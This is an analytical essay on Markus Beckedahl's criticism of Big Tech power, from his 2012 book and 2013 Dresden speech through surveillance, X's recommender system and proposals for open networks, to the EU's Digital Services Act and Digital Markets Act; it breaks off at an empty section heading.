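# Markus Beckedahl on Big Tech power and the concentration of AI

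## The 2012 book and the question of power

Markus Beckedahl is a German journalist and digital rights campaigner. He founded netzpolitik.org, a blog about internet policy that grew into a newsroom. According to his author note on the site, he was blogging on its original version in 2003, built it up as editor-in-chief from 2004 to 2022, and has not been part of the editorial team since 2024. In 2010 he helped found Digitale Gesellschaft ("digital society"), an association that campaigns for civil rights online. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie ("centre for digital rights and democracy"), for which he now writes, followed in 2025.

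Beckedahl's field is Netzpolitik, the politics of rights, rules and infrastructure on the internet. He treats it as a Machtfrage, a "question of power", about who controls digital technology and who can hold them to account. In ordinary German, to pose the Machtfrage is to force a decision about who is in charge. The word appears in the subtitle of the book he published in 2012 with the journalist Falk Lüke, *Die digitale Gesellschaft: Netzpolitik, Bürgerrechte und die Machtfrage* ("The digital society: internet policy, civil rights and the question of power"). The book focuses less on platform owners than his later criticism does. It covers Google, and perhaps Facebook, but also record companies, interior ministers and telephone operators.

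### A book for the year of the ACTA protests

The timing was good. In autumn 2011 the Pirate Party, a young party that had grown out of internet issues, won seats in Berlin's state parliament. The editors of APuZ's *Digitale Demokratie* (2012), an issue of a political journal for a general readership, wrote that this had pushed Netzpolitik into public view, and that people tended to forget the field had existed before the Pirates. The Bundestag had set up an inquiry into "the internet and digital society" in 2010. (The phrase was in the air. The association, the book and the inquiry all carry it.)

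ACTA, an international agreement against counterfeiting and piracy, came next. A year after the protests against it, Beckedahl (2013) gave a speech in Dresden with the same title as the book, *Die digitale Gesellschaft*. He recalled that hundreds of thousands of people had taken to German streets in sub-zero temperatures, while half the politicians had not yet grasped that the agreement existed. The European Parliament rejected ACTA in July 2012. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2012), the Greens' political foundation, published an article in its magazine on why democracy needed rethinking after that veto.

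According to Katrin Winkler's review in *Social Media* (2013), an issue of the German social movements journal Forschungsjournal Soziale Bewegungen, Beckedahl and Lüke begin with people's skills. They see one divide in society between people with and without internet access, and another between those who use the net as a tool for particular tasks and those who have built it into their whole day. They place politicians in the group that uses it for particular tasks, which explains their poor opinion of politicians' record on data protection, blocking websites to protect minors, and storing everybody's connection data for the police.

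Winkler's summary next names the Machtfrage, which concerns copyright and intellectual property, with open data as the demand. She then turns to the book's concerns about companies, which are that bosses can reach employees at any hour, that internet providers form monopolies, and that people lose control of their own data, for instance in cloud storage. Her examples of the monopolists are the telecoms operators, Apple, Google and eBay. The list shows the book's age because Amazon and Facebook are missing, though it ends in "etc."

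Extracts published in 2012 had similar targets. One, "Politiker und ihr Umgang mit dem Netz" ("Politicians and how they deal with the net"), opens with a 2007 television item in which six-year-olds questioned leading politicians about the internet. When Beckedahl retold the story in Dresden, he added that the justice minister, Brigitte Zypries, had asked an aide what a browser was. Spiegel Online printed another extract, on how the music business became an enemy of the internet. A third, "Vernetzt Euch!" ("Get connected!"), ran in the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* and took up the old foreign-policy formula of change through trade.

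The book calls for citizens and politicians to work out a new framework together, and expresses doubt that purely national law can still govern the net. Winkler recommended it to newcomers as an introduction but complained that it offered no concrete solutions. Going by her summary, the complaint is fair. It is also serious for a book about who can hold the powerful to account, because readers will want to know by what means, such as competition law, data protection authorities or public ownership.

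Winkler also criticised the book for not making proper use of research on how income and education shape people's access to the net and what they get out of it. This criticism applies to the whole movement too, because people who live online can easily take their own habits for everyone's interests. The editors of Forschungsjournal Soziale Bewegungen remarked on the fondness for technology that dominated the Netzpolitik avant-garde. They also cited the protest researcher Dieter Rucht, who had pointed out that participation in street protest in Germany fell and then levelled off as the internet spread from the late 1990s, and who thought that people usually overestimate what online protest achieves. The campaign against ACTA is the obvious counterexample, since an online mobilisation brought crowds onto the streets and the agreement failed, but the editors conceded that few similar campaigns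 had followed.

Markus Seifert's *Mobilisierung für alle?* (2012), which Winkler discussed in the same review, offers a better reply on the social question. Seifert used four waves of nationwide telephone interviews to study whom the internet draws into political communication. People with jobs, higher incomes and more education were more likely to have access, but he found no such social selection in how the internet led people to political information. Its effect on political conversation was stronger among people with little interest in politics, and older people gained more than younger ones. These findings do not fit the suspicion that the internet only gave more of a voice to people who were already privileged. Still, Seifert saw no great gain for democratic practice in Germany overall.

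### Dresden, February 2013

Beckedahl gave the speech on 17 February 2013 at the Staatsschauspiel, the city's main theatre, speaking without a script and showing slides. The speech is separate from the book and looser. It is useful here for its cases, because in each one we can ask who holds the power.

Take the e-book. Someone who buys one, Beckedahl told the audience, gets a right of use that the seller can withdraw. Amazon had done this with George Orwell's *1984*, of all books. A seller had offered it on Amazon's marketplace and people had bought it legally. Then it emerged that nobody had cleared the rights, and Amazon removed the book from every Kindle. He asked his listeners to imagine Amazon climbing into their home at night, taking the book from the kitchen table and leaving a tenner behind. The power here lies with a shop that can still reach into the device after the sale. But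 a copyright problem set the deletion off, and copyright law, as he explained, generally forbids customers to break the copy protection that ties them to the shop. Amazon's grip was partly the law's grip. (His own book came out in print, as an ePub and as a PDF. There was no Kindle edition.)

He thought the licence was the larger problem. The owner of a printed book or a record can lend it, leave it to their grandchildren or destroy it. The owner of an iPhone full of music has bought only permission to use that music, under terms that rule out inheritance. Microsoft once sold copy-protected music with a promise that it would play everywhere, but this meant only where Windows ran. Two years later it introduced a new standard, and customers were supposed to buy their music again. In these cases whoever writes the terms has the power, and most people don't notice until something disappears because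 they haven't read the terms.

In a short passage on lobbying, Beckedahl discussed face recognition and what it would do to marriages in the Rhineland if software could search everybody's carnival photos. Google and Facebook, he said, had decided against extending the function to Europe because of its complicated data protection rules. He added that such global companies have little interest in strict European rules and fight them with massive lobbying. He gave no figures and named no particular law, so the claim rests on his word. His example also suggests that the companies' power had some limits, since European law was already constraining them, which is presumably why they thought it worth lobbying against.

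The state also uses telephone data. In February 2011, during a blockade against a neo-Nazi march, police in Dresden collected the mobile phone records of everyone in the city centre, which turned out to be unlawful. Police in Berlin did something similar after a series of car fires, so anyone living in Kreuzberg or Friedrichshain with a phone switched on became a suspect. The man they caught did not own a phone. Beckedahl concluded that nobody should collect such data, because once they exist somebody will use them. The arsonist's case supports this less than he wanted, because it shows only that the method missed one culprit, and others do carry phones. The stronger point is that the police had put whole districts under suspicion to look for one man, and the residents learned of it only because Beckedahl and his colleagues stumbled on the story.

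The phone companies played an active part in keeping these records. The Green politician Malte Spitz had to sue Deutsche Telekom to see six months of his own. A law requiring providers to store everyone's connection data for six months had failed as unconstitutional, but by Beckedahl's account the providers kept storing it because they already had the equipment, and the security authorities readily used it. The state can thus use data that a company has stored, and neither has to ask the customer.

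He made the same kind of argument about net neutrality, the principle that network operators carry all data alike. The internet's designers had left decisions to the users at the ends of the network, so that nobody in the middle could choose what gets through, as a cable television company does. German operators were now installing equipment to manage traffic. One contract, called "SuperFlat Internet", forbade peer-to-peer communication, in which one computer connects directly to another. Beckedahl took this to be how the internet works in the first place. Other clauses ruled out internet telephony or instant messaging, and it was unclear whether this included Skype or Facebook. He said the issue was whether someone could found the Facebook of tomorrow without asking permission. He also warned that China used the same equipment for censorship, and that the only difference was a configuration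 file. The censorship warning is speculative, because it assumes a government that wants to censor and courts that let it, but the commercial concern doesn't depend on it.

Beckedahl compared Facebook to a shopping centre. People have a right to assemble on a public street and can go to court if the authorities forbid it, but in a shopping centre security staff can remove demonstrators under the house rules. Facebook had 25 million users in Germany. Its terms ran to 47,000 characters, which he printed out but neither finished nor fully understood. Its moderators or algorithms removed a *New Yorker* cartoon of Adam and Eve because it showed nipples. Friends of his lost access to their group for several days and got it back because they happened to reach a regional Facebook manager through Twitter. Groups and users also disappeared from the site during the protests of the Egyptian revolution.

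The lack of any appeal bothered Beckedahl most, as a comparison late in the speech shows. Microsoft had deleted the blog of the Chinese dissident Michael Anti after Chinese state security contacted the company, and Anti could do nothing except make it public. In Germany in 2009, the family minister, Ursula von der Leyen, wanted the federal police to send internet providers a daily list of sites to block under a voluntary agreement. Beckedahl contrasted both cases with the old German office that puts harmful books and records on an index. That office also censors, but it does so openly, and the people it censors can object. He didn't admire the index, which he had used as a boy to find the coolest albums. Still, he thought the American company obliging a dictatorship and the German minister with a good cause had made the same mistake of settling questions of free speech where no court could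 review the decision.

### Free licences as a counterweight

His remedy came from free software. By default, copyright reserves all rights until 70 years after the author's death, so anyone who wants to use a work has to ask. This did little harm when most people who published had lawyers, but now everybody publishes.

Beckedahl used Wikipedia to show why free licences are needed. Without one, the second author of an article would need a contract with the first, the third would need contracts with both, and so on, so ten authors would need 45 contracts. A free licence replaces these with one standard permission, which every author grants in advance, for anyone to use, copy, change and share the work. Beckedahl called it a "hack" because it takes its legal force from copyright. The programmer Richard Stallman had worked it out for software decades earlier, for a political reason. According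 to Beckedahl, Stallman thought it a danger to democracy for single companies such as Microsoft to own infrastructure. Beckedahl plainly liked this argument, and he added that nearly all of the internet's infrastructure runs on free software and open standards.

Creative Commons, an American organisation, wrote similar licences for texts, pictures and music. Beckedahl used them himself. *Jahrbuch Netzpolitik 2012*, his blog's yearbook, let anyone copy its contents under the same conditions (Beckedahl and Meister, 2012). In the speech he contrasted such projects with companies, comparing OpenStreetMap, with more than a million contributors, to Google Maps, and open teaching materials to the textbook publishers. He was about 13 when the Berlin Wall fell, and his atlas still showed it for the rest of his schooldays because there was no money for new ones.

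Free licences and free software work against a large company when the product is something many people can write, draw or program together, such as an encyclopaedia or a map, which is then hard for anyone to take away. A later version of this argument concerns AI models that anyone can download. Free licences and software help much less when people use a service because other people are on it. Beckedahl praised the photo site Flickr for its 250 to 300 million freely licensed pictures, which he put at eight per cent of the total, though his own numbers give nearer seven. All of those pictures sat on one company's servers, and the right to copy them gave nobody a say in how Flickr was run. If the internet already ran on free software, as he said, that had not stopped 25 million Germans from ending up on one company's platform.

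In 2013 Beckedahl was still writing more about copyright than about concentration. The printed speech gives copyright about sixteen pages, including slides, and Facebook and similar platforms about six. When he spoke of near-monopolies, he meant textbook publishers. When YouTube blocked music videos in Germany over a dispute with GEMA, the composers' collecting society, he called both sides evil and told them to reach an agreement so that people could watch. He had reason to emphasise copyright, because its enforcement brought many of the public demands for money that Google probably did not. He cited an estimate by consumer advice centres that 4.3 million Germans had received a lawyer's warning letter over file-sharing, usually demanding around 1,000 euros.

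He had no similar remedy for Facebook. He partly wished for a version run like public broadcasting, but decided against the idea because he thought the committees would spend ten years discussing where to put the next button.

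## Platform owners and public debate, 2013 to 2026

Less than four months after the Dresden speech, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency. The documents revealed that the NSA and its British partner GCHQ were collecting communications worldwide. Beckedahl now regards that summer as a missed chance. In *Die Entkernung der Demokratie* ("The hollowing out of democracy"), an essay for the monthly *Blätter*, Beckedahl (2025) recalled two weeks of German outrage after the news that the Americans had also tapped Angela Merkel's phone. Barack Obama promised her that this would stop. In Beckedahl's telling, that ended the debate about how Germany could build its own infrastructure without connections to the NSA, and companies and public offices went back to asking whether to rent their cloud servers from Amazon,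 Microsoft or Google.

At the time, Beckedahl focused more on the secret services than on the companies. In their foreword to *Überwachtes Netz*, a collection of essays on the scandal, Beckedahl and Meister (2013) wrote that the services led a life of their own, as a state within the state. Beckedahl (2014), in *Jahrbuch Netzpolitik 2013*, treated the companies mainly as the place where the agencies went for data. American laws and secret courts forced the companies to give access to their databases, and the agencies hacked them as well. He wanted journalists to encrypt their messages, and citizens to demand protection for whistleblowers and tighter control of Germany's own services. He also called for independent infrastructure, in the form of a more decentralised internet with local networks run by volunteers, but his purpose was to make spying harder. This older account was fairer to the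 companies than the 2025 version, in which Big Tech simply "cooperates" with the agencies.

The chance may also have been missed because nobody was ready to take it. The privacy campaigner Caspar Bowden had warned about American surveillance law before Snowden, and was disappointed that European campaigners had not taken the subject up. Beckedahl replied on netzpolitik.org that the few organisations in the field had hardly any money, faced urgent problems everywhere, and had no time to study American secret courts.

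Beckedahl's own writing does not clearly show when the owners of platforms replaced the secret services as his main worry. The editorial of *Jahrbuch Netzpolitik 2014* (2014) still named surveillance as the dominant theme. In 2015, in *Edward Snowden über „Ich hab nichts zu verbergen“*, Beckedahl passed on Snowden's answer to people who think privacy is only for those with secrets. Dachwitz, Rebiger and Fanta (2018) collected proposals for curbing the platforms in *Den Datenfischern die Netze kappen*, ranging from stricter data protection to breaking the companies up. Beckedahl (2026) called for the break-up of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in *Jenseits der Plattformlogik* ("Beyond the logic of platforms"), a reworking of the *Blätter* essay. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is a plausible turning point, because it is the only change of ownership Beckedahl describes from his own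 experience.

### The diagnosis of 2025

The *Blätter* essay grew out of a keynote to Netzwerk Recherche, an association of investigative journalists. Beckedahl begins with the support for Donald Trump among the richest people in the world, then turns to how much Germany depends on their companies. He writes that Microsoft software runs on 99 percent of the computers in public administration. Google, Microsoft and Amazon divide the cloud market among themselves, and more than 80 percent of people in Germany use Meta's WhatsApp.

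He footnotes none of this, though he footnotes much else. Both percentages are plausible, but without a source a reader cannot tell what year they describe or whether "administration" includes every town hall. The WhatsApp figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, since people who use WhatsApp may use Signal as well. He needs a measure of how much of people's online life takes place on a few services, and *Digitaler Neustart* (Andree and Peifer, 2024) provides one. It puts Google's share of the time people spend at 88 percent for search, YouTube's at 78 percent for free video and Meta's at 85 percent for social media. These figures support his point about concentration in the media better than his own do, but they don't cover office software.

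Beckedahl calls the work of Musk's DOGE team a putsch carried out with software instead of tanks. Given a free hand by the president, Musk and his team went through American government agencies, officially to save money, and copied data on where people lived, what they earned and what they had told the police. By the time some courts declared the copying illegal, the data were already on the team's laptops. Drawing on reports in *Wired* and on CNN, Beckedahl argues that the real purpose was to prepare mass deportations. He goes too far when he includes how Americans vote in his list of copied data. American voter files show whether someone voted and, in many states, which party they registered with, but the ballot is secret. "Putsch" is also a strange word for something done on the authority of an elected president. His account is most useful on timing, because a court that forbids copying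 can't easily undo what has already been copied.

He says the copied data now feed the software of Palantir, an American company that builds analysis systems for police forces and intelligence agencies. Police in several German states already use its products. He asks what would happen if the far-right AfD won a state election and took over those systems, along with the stored connection data and biometric video surveillance that the federal government is planning. He adds a claim by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, that the company's board once discussed boosting parties like the AfD to get a friendlier climate for regulation. This is one person's account of a discussion that may not have led to a decision. In the 2026 version, Beckedahl asks how anyone knows that such boosting isn't already happening. His question is a reasonable argument for letting outsiders inspect the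 systems, but it isn't evidence that anyone boosted a party.

His answer to all this is data protection, which he calls fire protection for democracy, with collecting less data as the emergency exit. Collecting less is the stronger safeguard, because in his own scenario a new government replaces the heads of agencies and ignores the rules, including data protection law. Data that nobody collected are safe even then. He had reached the same conclusion in Dresden about the phone records, and the DOGE story supports it better than the case of the Berlin arsonist did.

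Beckedahl also worries about dependence on American suppliers. In a thought experiment, he imagines that reporters find the Trump family in the next Panama Papers and the president imposes sanctions on their newsroom. Microsoft might then have to cut off the newsroom's email and files. This could happen without a secret service, as long as the supplier obeyed its own government. The American Cloud Act deals with data for criminal investigations, and spying on foreigners rests mainly on other laws, so his claim that the act obliges US companies to work with intelligence services is imprecise.

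X, formerly Twitter, seems almost harmless to Beckedahl by comparison. He had more than 400,000 followers there in its best days and no longer posts. He writes that one man now manipulates what people see there to serve his business and his politics. Politicians and journalists each stay because the other group is there. He proposes that newsrooms stop quoting and embedding X posts, since most politicians also post elsewhere. Few institutions have shown much interest in leaving. Early in 2026, after X had allowed users to generate sexualised deepfakes, netzpolitik.org asked members of parliament, ministries and the European Commission why they were still there. According to the headline of netzpolitik.org's *Digitale Gewalt* (2026), they were staying.

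### Delivery as part of press freedom

A year later, Beckedahl (2026) turned the worry about X into a legal argument in *Pressefreiheit entscheidet sich in der Regulierung von Big Tech* ("Press freedom will be decided in the regulation of Big Tech"). He starts from a 2003 case about newspaper carriers in which, by his account, Germany's Constitutional Court held that newspaper delivery falls under Article 5 of the constitution, which protects press freedom. He argues that the recommender systems of X, Google, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI now do the delivering, and that a newspaper that may print what it likes but cannot reach its readers is not free in practice.

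He concludes too quickly that the court's reasoning applies unchanged online. Basic rights primarily bind the state and apply to private companies only indirectly, through the laws parliament passes and the way courts interpret them. The decision is therefore more useful to someone who wants parliament to regulate distribution than to a publisher who wants to sue Meta over a week of low reach. Newspaper carriers deliver to people who have ordered the paper, so the closest online equivalent is a platform failing to show a post to the account's own followers. Being recommended to strangers is more like getting a good spot at the kiosk, since every ranking has to place someone lower.

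Some of Beckedahl's examples involve platforms making posts less visible without removing them. In 2024 Meta stopped recommending political posts on Instagram by default from accounts that users did not follow. Anyone could still look the posts up, but they no longer appeared where people discover new accounts. Facebook went further in early 2018, when it began ranking posts by media and brands below private ones in the main feed. Publishers lost their reach within weeks. Some newsrooms had recently laid off writers and moved into video, relying on viewing figures that Facebook had overstated for years.

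Beckedahl's best point is that an editor can challenge the deletion of an article more easily than a change in how the platform recommends it. If a platform deletes an article, the editor can complain, and the platform has to give a reason. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has also required very large platforms to warn a media outlet before they remove or restrict its content for breaking their terms, and to give it 24 hours to respond. If the platform changes the weights in its recommender system, the editor sees only a drop in traffic. The cause could be a dull headline, a slow news week or a change by the platform, and nobody outside the company can tell which. The editor has nobody in particular to ask and cannot show that anyone has interfered with their rights, which makes those rights hard to defend. This is why Beckedahl cares so much about researchers' access to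 platform data.

The uncertainty also leads editors and video makers to disguise or avoid sensitive words for fear that a filter will throttle their work, though nobody knows whether this helps. Beckedahl counts this as interference with editorial independence, even though no platform ordered them to do it.

He also cites his centre's study of federal ministries on X, which found that in February 2026 the health ministry reached on average less than 1.2 percent of its roughly 330,000 followers, or fewer than 3,960 people. That is poor reach for a ministry that may need to warn the public, but it is weak evidence that X demoted its posts. Many followers may have left X or stopped looking, and the posts may not have been appealing. It would be more useful to compare the figure with the ministry's reach before Musk took over, or with its reach on another network in the same month. Ministry posts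 on deportation, crime and sport did reach people, so the subject clearly mattered.

### Whether X favours the right

Beckedahl states flatly that X's algorithm prefers content from the far right and keeps news organisations small. The best German test of the political half of this claim is *Digitalisiert, politisiert, polarisiert?*, a University of Potsdam study by Verwiebe, Philipp and colleagues (2025). The researchers set up 268 accounts, 66 of them on X, that posed as people aged 21 to 25. Software ran each account for about an hour a day in the last month before the federal election of February 2025. When a post on X contained one of an account's keywords, the account opened it, stayed for 5 to 15 seconds and liked it one time in four. None of the accounts declared a party preference, and 45 showed no political interest at all and looked for content on topics such as comedy and dogs.

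Posts related to the AfD appeared soonest and most often. On TikTok, the first one appeared after 11 or 12 minutes on average, while the first related to the Social Democrats took about 70 minutes. Half of all party-related content on TikTok concerned the AfD. The researchers found a similar pattern on X.

This supports Beckedahl, but the AfD also came first on YouTube and Instagram, and Musk owns none of the other three platforms. If Musk's politics were the main cause, X should stand out. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, the foundation that published the study, attributes part of the AfD's lead to its early start and heavy posting. Much of the analysis also identifies party content by hashtag, so an opponent who writes #afd under an angry post adds to the AfD's total.

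A system that rewards whatever holds attention could produce the same result without any political intention. Beckedahl makes this argument himself, writing that recommender systems give conflict an advantage over careful reporting. *Big Tech gibt den Ton an*, a research digest from the German media regulator Medienanstalt NRW, cites work by Milli and colleagues (2025) on engagement and the amplification of divisive content. The same explanation could apply to American figures. Pew Research Center (2026) compared government accounts on X and found that federal agencies got far more likes and reposts per post in the first year of Trump's second term than in Joe Biden's last year. X's ranking may have contributed, but so may an audience that had moved to the right or agencies that had learned to provoke.

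The Potsdam study used test accounts, so it can't show whether what people see on X changes their minds. An expert at a Science Media Center press briefing two days before the election, *Soziale Medien, Recht und die Wahl in Deutschland* (2025), said that posts by parties and candidates mostly reach their own supporters. The Potsdam result doesn't fit well with that, since accounts without a party still got plenty of AfD content, though they were new and had no friends or history. Results among voters under 25 don't settle the question, because the AfD gained 14 points to reach 21 percent, but Die Linke, on the left, came first with a quarter of the vote. Beckedahl's worry about one man's control over a feed holds up even if the effect on votes turns out to be small. His claim about which way X leans has some support, but he offers little evidence that Musk made it lean that way, beyond reports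 that Musk boosted his own account.

### Public broadcasters and open protocols

In 2013 Beckedahl dropped the idea of a public-service Facebook because of the committees. He still expects that people would discuss any single European platform for so long that it would never get built, so he now wants many services that exchange posts through a shared open protocol, much as email providers exchange mail. One such protocol, ActivityPub, connects the Fediverse, a network of independent services that includes Mastodon for short messages and PeerTube for video. Bluesky uses another, the AT Protocol.

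Beckedahl would build on Germany's public broadcasters, whose streaming libraries already have millions of user accounts under strict data protection. He would add comments and discussion to these libraries and connect them to the Fediverse. Broadcasters and public authorities would have to run at least one official account on an open network. He praises a few early efforts, including the Public Spaces Incubator, in which ARD, ZDF and broadcasters from four other countries develop open-source tools for better debate, and six fellowships of 10,000 euros each from the innovation unit of the regional broadcaster SWR and its partners.

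To go further he asks for ten percent of the public broadcasting budget, to spend on technological sovereignty, by which he means infrastructure that is independent, open and at arm's length from the state. He doesn't put this in euros. The household broadcasting fee brings in roughly nine billion a year, so a tenth would be about 900 million, against 60,000 for the SWR fellowships. Nor does he say which programmes or orchestras should go to pay for it, or why ten percent and not three. The proposal is missing from the 2026 version. What his centre has put to parliament is more modest. According to its entry in the Lobbyregister, *Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie* (2026), the centre proposed a federal funding programme for the Fediverse in September 2025, with its own line in the budget. (The centre itself lives mostly on one donor, the foundation Demokratie-Stiftung Campact, which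 gave it between 260,000 and 270,000 euros in 2025.)

Money alone would not bring in users, who go where others already are and, as Kettemann notes in teaching slides on digital regulation, are often reluctant to switch. Most people with a streaming account got it to watch television rather than to join a social network. The open networks are still tiny. Netzbegrünung (2025), an association close to the Greens, estimated that at most 10,000 accounts a day were active on Bluesky in Germany, probably fewer, and that Mastodon had been about the same size in 2024. A health ministry post that does poorly on X may still reach 4,000 readers, although readers and active accounts are different measures. Open protocols help with part of this, because someone who joins a small service can talk to everyone on the connected ones, but they can't talk to their friends on Instagram unless Meta allows it.

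Beckedahl deals with moderation quickly. He points out that the broadcasters already employ plenty of people to look after their Facebook, Instagram and X accounts, and that these people could do the work. But at present Meta or X runs the filters and answers for the platform. A broadcaster with its own servers would have to do that too, including dealing with illegal posts at any hour. It would also be a public body deleting citizens' opinions, which is bound to lead to court cases. That counts in its favour by the standard Beckedahl set in Dresden, where he objected that nobody could appeal against Facebook's decisions.

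Beckedahl warns that the AfD could attack the public broadcasters, perhaps paralyse them, if it came to power in some of the states, and he gives this as a reason to hurry. The same risk is a harder objection to making the broadcasters the main home of public debate online. Independent servers could keep running without them, but the millions of accounts would still be with the broadcasters.

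## The DSA and DMA as limits on concentration, 2020 to 2026

New open networks would take years to build, even with a tenth of the broadcasting budget. The EU has passed two laws for the platforms people already use, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The European Commission proposed both in December 2020, the European Parliament adopted them in July 2022, and by March 2024 they applied in full. The Berlin daily taz reported their adoption under a headline about gentle reins for the digital companies.

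Beckedahl was running netzpolitik.org when the proposals came out. The newsroom had high hopes at first, judging by the headlines on the site's *Schlagwort* page for the DSA. It ran one about a "platform constitution" and added below it that even breaking up the companies was possible. After the negotiators agreed on the DSA, the site published a commentary headed "That is not yet a platform constitution". These headlines reflect the newsroom's views, not necessarily Beckedahl's. In his 2025 *Blätter* essay, he calls the two laws a counter-model to self-regulation, but no reason to celebrate yet. He thinks the Commission enforces them timidly and that they don't address the core of the problem, a business that tracks people and sells their attention.

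### The DMA and market power

Of the two laws, only the DMA aims directly at market power. Ordinary competition law deals with abuses after they happen. The Commission has to define a market, show that a company dominates it and prove an abuse, and the company can fight every step in court. When Piétron and Staab (2021) explained the draft laws in *Blätter*, in *EU gegen Big Tech*, the first EU case against Google was still in court after ten years. The DMA skips most of these steps by setting duties in advance for gatekeepers, companies that other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers.

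The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it had an annual EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last year. The company must also run a "core platform service", such as a search engine, social network, app store or messenger, in at least three member states. That service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A company can try to rebut the presumption. In 2023 and 2024 the Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

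The DMA's duties respond to the ways platforms keep their users. The Weizenbaum-Institut's booklet *Plattformmacht* explains that a slightly larger network is more useful to everyone on it, so people move there and the smaller one becomes even less useful. Leaving is harder if people have to leave their photos, contacts and playlists behind. Gatekeepers must let people remove preinstalled apps and take their data elsewhere. Apple and Google must allow other app stores on their phones, and developers may tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above a rival's, use data from the merchants on its marketplace to compete with them, or combine a person's data across its services without consent.

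Interoperability matters most for Beckedahl's plans, but the DMA requires it only of messengers, not of social networks such as Instagram. WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger must connect to smaller messengers that ask for it, first for messages between two people, later for groups and calls. Piétron and Staab had already pointed out that the draft lacked open protocols between platforms. The final law required the Commission to consider adding social networks at its first review, due in May 2026. In July 2026, Gullo (2026) criticised the outcome in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up Behind Big Tech's Gates*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. This gap harms Beckedahl's open alternatives more than any other in the two laws, because without a connection to the large networks they have to win over whole circles of friends at once.

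Fines can reach ten percent of worldwide turnover, or twenty percent for a repeat offence. After three decisions against the same gatekeeper within eight years, the Commission can open an investigation into systematic non-compliance. If the company has also kept or extended its position, the Commission can order it to sell parts of its business or temporarily ban it from buying other companies.

### The DSA and the treatment of users

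The DSA deals with how services treat content and the people who post it, so a company could hold 90 percent of a market and still comply. Platforms that remove or restrict a post must tell the user why. The user can complain to the platform free of charge, then go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. This answers much of Beckedahl's complaint in Dresden that nobody could appeal against Facebook's decisions.

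Stricter duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Heidebrecht and Tokarski (2026), in *EU-Binnenmarkt und Online‑Plattformen*, a study for the Berlin think tank SWP, list 416.6 million users for YouTube and 259 million each for Instagram and Facebook. They doubt that the number of users reflects risk, because TikTok has fewer users than these platforms but, in their view, does disproportionate harm. Companies above the threshold must assess every year the risks their services create for fundamental rights, including media freedom, and for elections, children and public health. They must also reduce those risks and pay outside auditors to check.

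The DSA also requires every platform that uses a recommender system to state the system's main parameters in its terms, and very large platforms must offer a version that does not profile the user. When Beckedahl asked in 2025 where the requirements for transparent filtering were, some already existed, but they are limited. An editor learns very little from knowing that a feed weighs "interactions" and "relevance", and Heidebrecht and Tokarski also find the disclosure duties insufficient.

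Article 40 goes further by letting researchers who study such risks apply for a platform's internal data. They apply to the national authority in the country where the company has its European seat, and they have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and protect the data. If the authority approves them, it sends the request to the platform, which can ask for changes on grounds such as security or trade secrets. There is a simpler route for data that anyone can see on the platform. The detailed rules for internal data took effect only in October 2025. The authority for Google, Meta, TikTok and X is in Ireland, the country Beckedahl blames for weak data protection, although it is not the regulator that handles data protection there.

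Fines under the DSA can reach six percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December 2026, Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used faked videos or images of public figures. Meta can now read the file and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators gives its view before the Commission can decide and impose a fine.

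### Complaints about ranking

In September 2026 Beckedahl objected that editors can contest a deletion but not an ordinary change in ranking. He said Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which contains the rule on 24 hours' warning, has the same gap.

The legal texts support him on ordinary ranking, but the complaint rights cover more than deletion. The DSA requires platforms to explain demotions they make because they consider a post illegal or against their terms. Article 18 also covers reduced visibility when the platform's reason is a breach of its terms. It protects only outlets that have declared to the platform that they are editorially independent and subject to media regulation or a recognised press code, and it has exceptions, including measures to protect children. Neither rule would have helped publishers against Facebook's 2018 change, because Facebook did not accuse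 any newspaper of breaking its terms.

A right to reasons for every ranking would be almost useless, because a feed involves billions of rankings and most of the reasons would read the same. An editor needs to know whether the platform changed something in a particular week and how that affected news sites as a group. Researchers with Article 40 data could find this out, but only months later, and their results would not bring back lost readers. The results could still give the Commission grounds to act, since the yearly risk assessments have to cover recommender systems.

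The Commission has begun to use that power. In a preliminary decision in July 2026, it found that Instagram and Facebook encourage addictive use. MediaPost (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms, infinite scrolling and autoplay among the features at issue. The decision concerned compulsive use rather than whether news reaches people. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, also describes the year's cases as centred on children's safety and addictive design. Starting there is sensible, but it does not yet address Beckedahl's question about newspapers.

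The DMA bans a gatekeeper from favouring its own services in rankings and requires fair conditions for businesses that depend on a search engine. In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation under these rules into whether Google was demoting news publishers in search because they carried content from commercial partners. Google says its policy fights spam. A decision against Google would give publishers a ranking rule they could invoke, at least in search.

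### The advertising business

Beckedahl writes that the two laws came out of one of the biggest lobbying battles in EU history and still leave "surveillance capitalism" in place, by which he means a system that turns attention into money, records behaviour and rewards outrage. He says that accepting the wrong cookie on a news site can reveal the visit to several hundred companies. He blames an alliance of Big Tech and publishers for defending this system in the name of press freedom. This complicates his other argument, that publishers are victims of the platforms. Publishers can be both victims of the platforms and defenders of tracking, but one that depends on tracking for income will want protection from Facebook's ranking more than an end to tracking.

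Beckedahl is right that neither law bans advertising based on profiles. The DSA forbids it for children and for sensitive data such as religion or health, and leaves the rest to consent. The case against Meta dealt more directly with the core of the business. Meta had made users in the EU choose between paying a monthly fee and letting it combine their data for personalised advertising. In April 2025 the Commission ruled that this broke the DMA, because people who refused consent should get an equivalent service that uses less of their data. In December 2025 Meta agreed to offer such a choice from January 2026. "Leaves intact" is too strong, because the decision made Meta offer a version of its product with less tracking, although most people may click through as before and Meta still earns its money from advertising.

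### Regulator and trade negotiator

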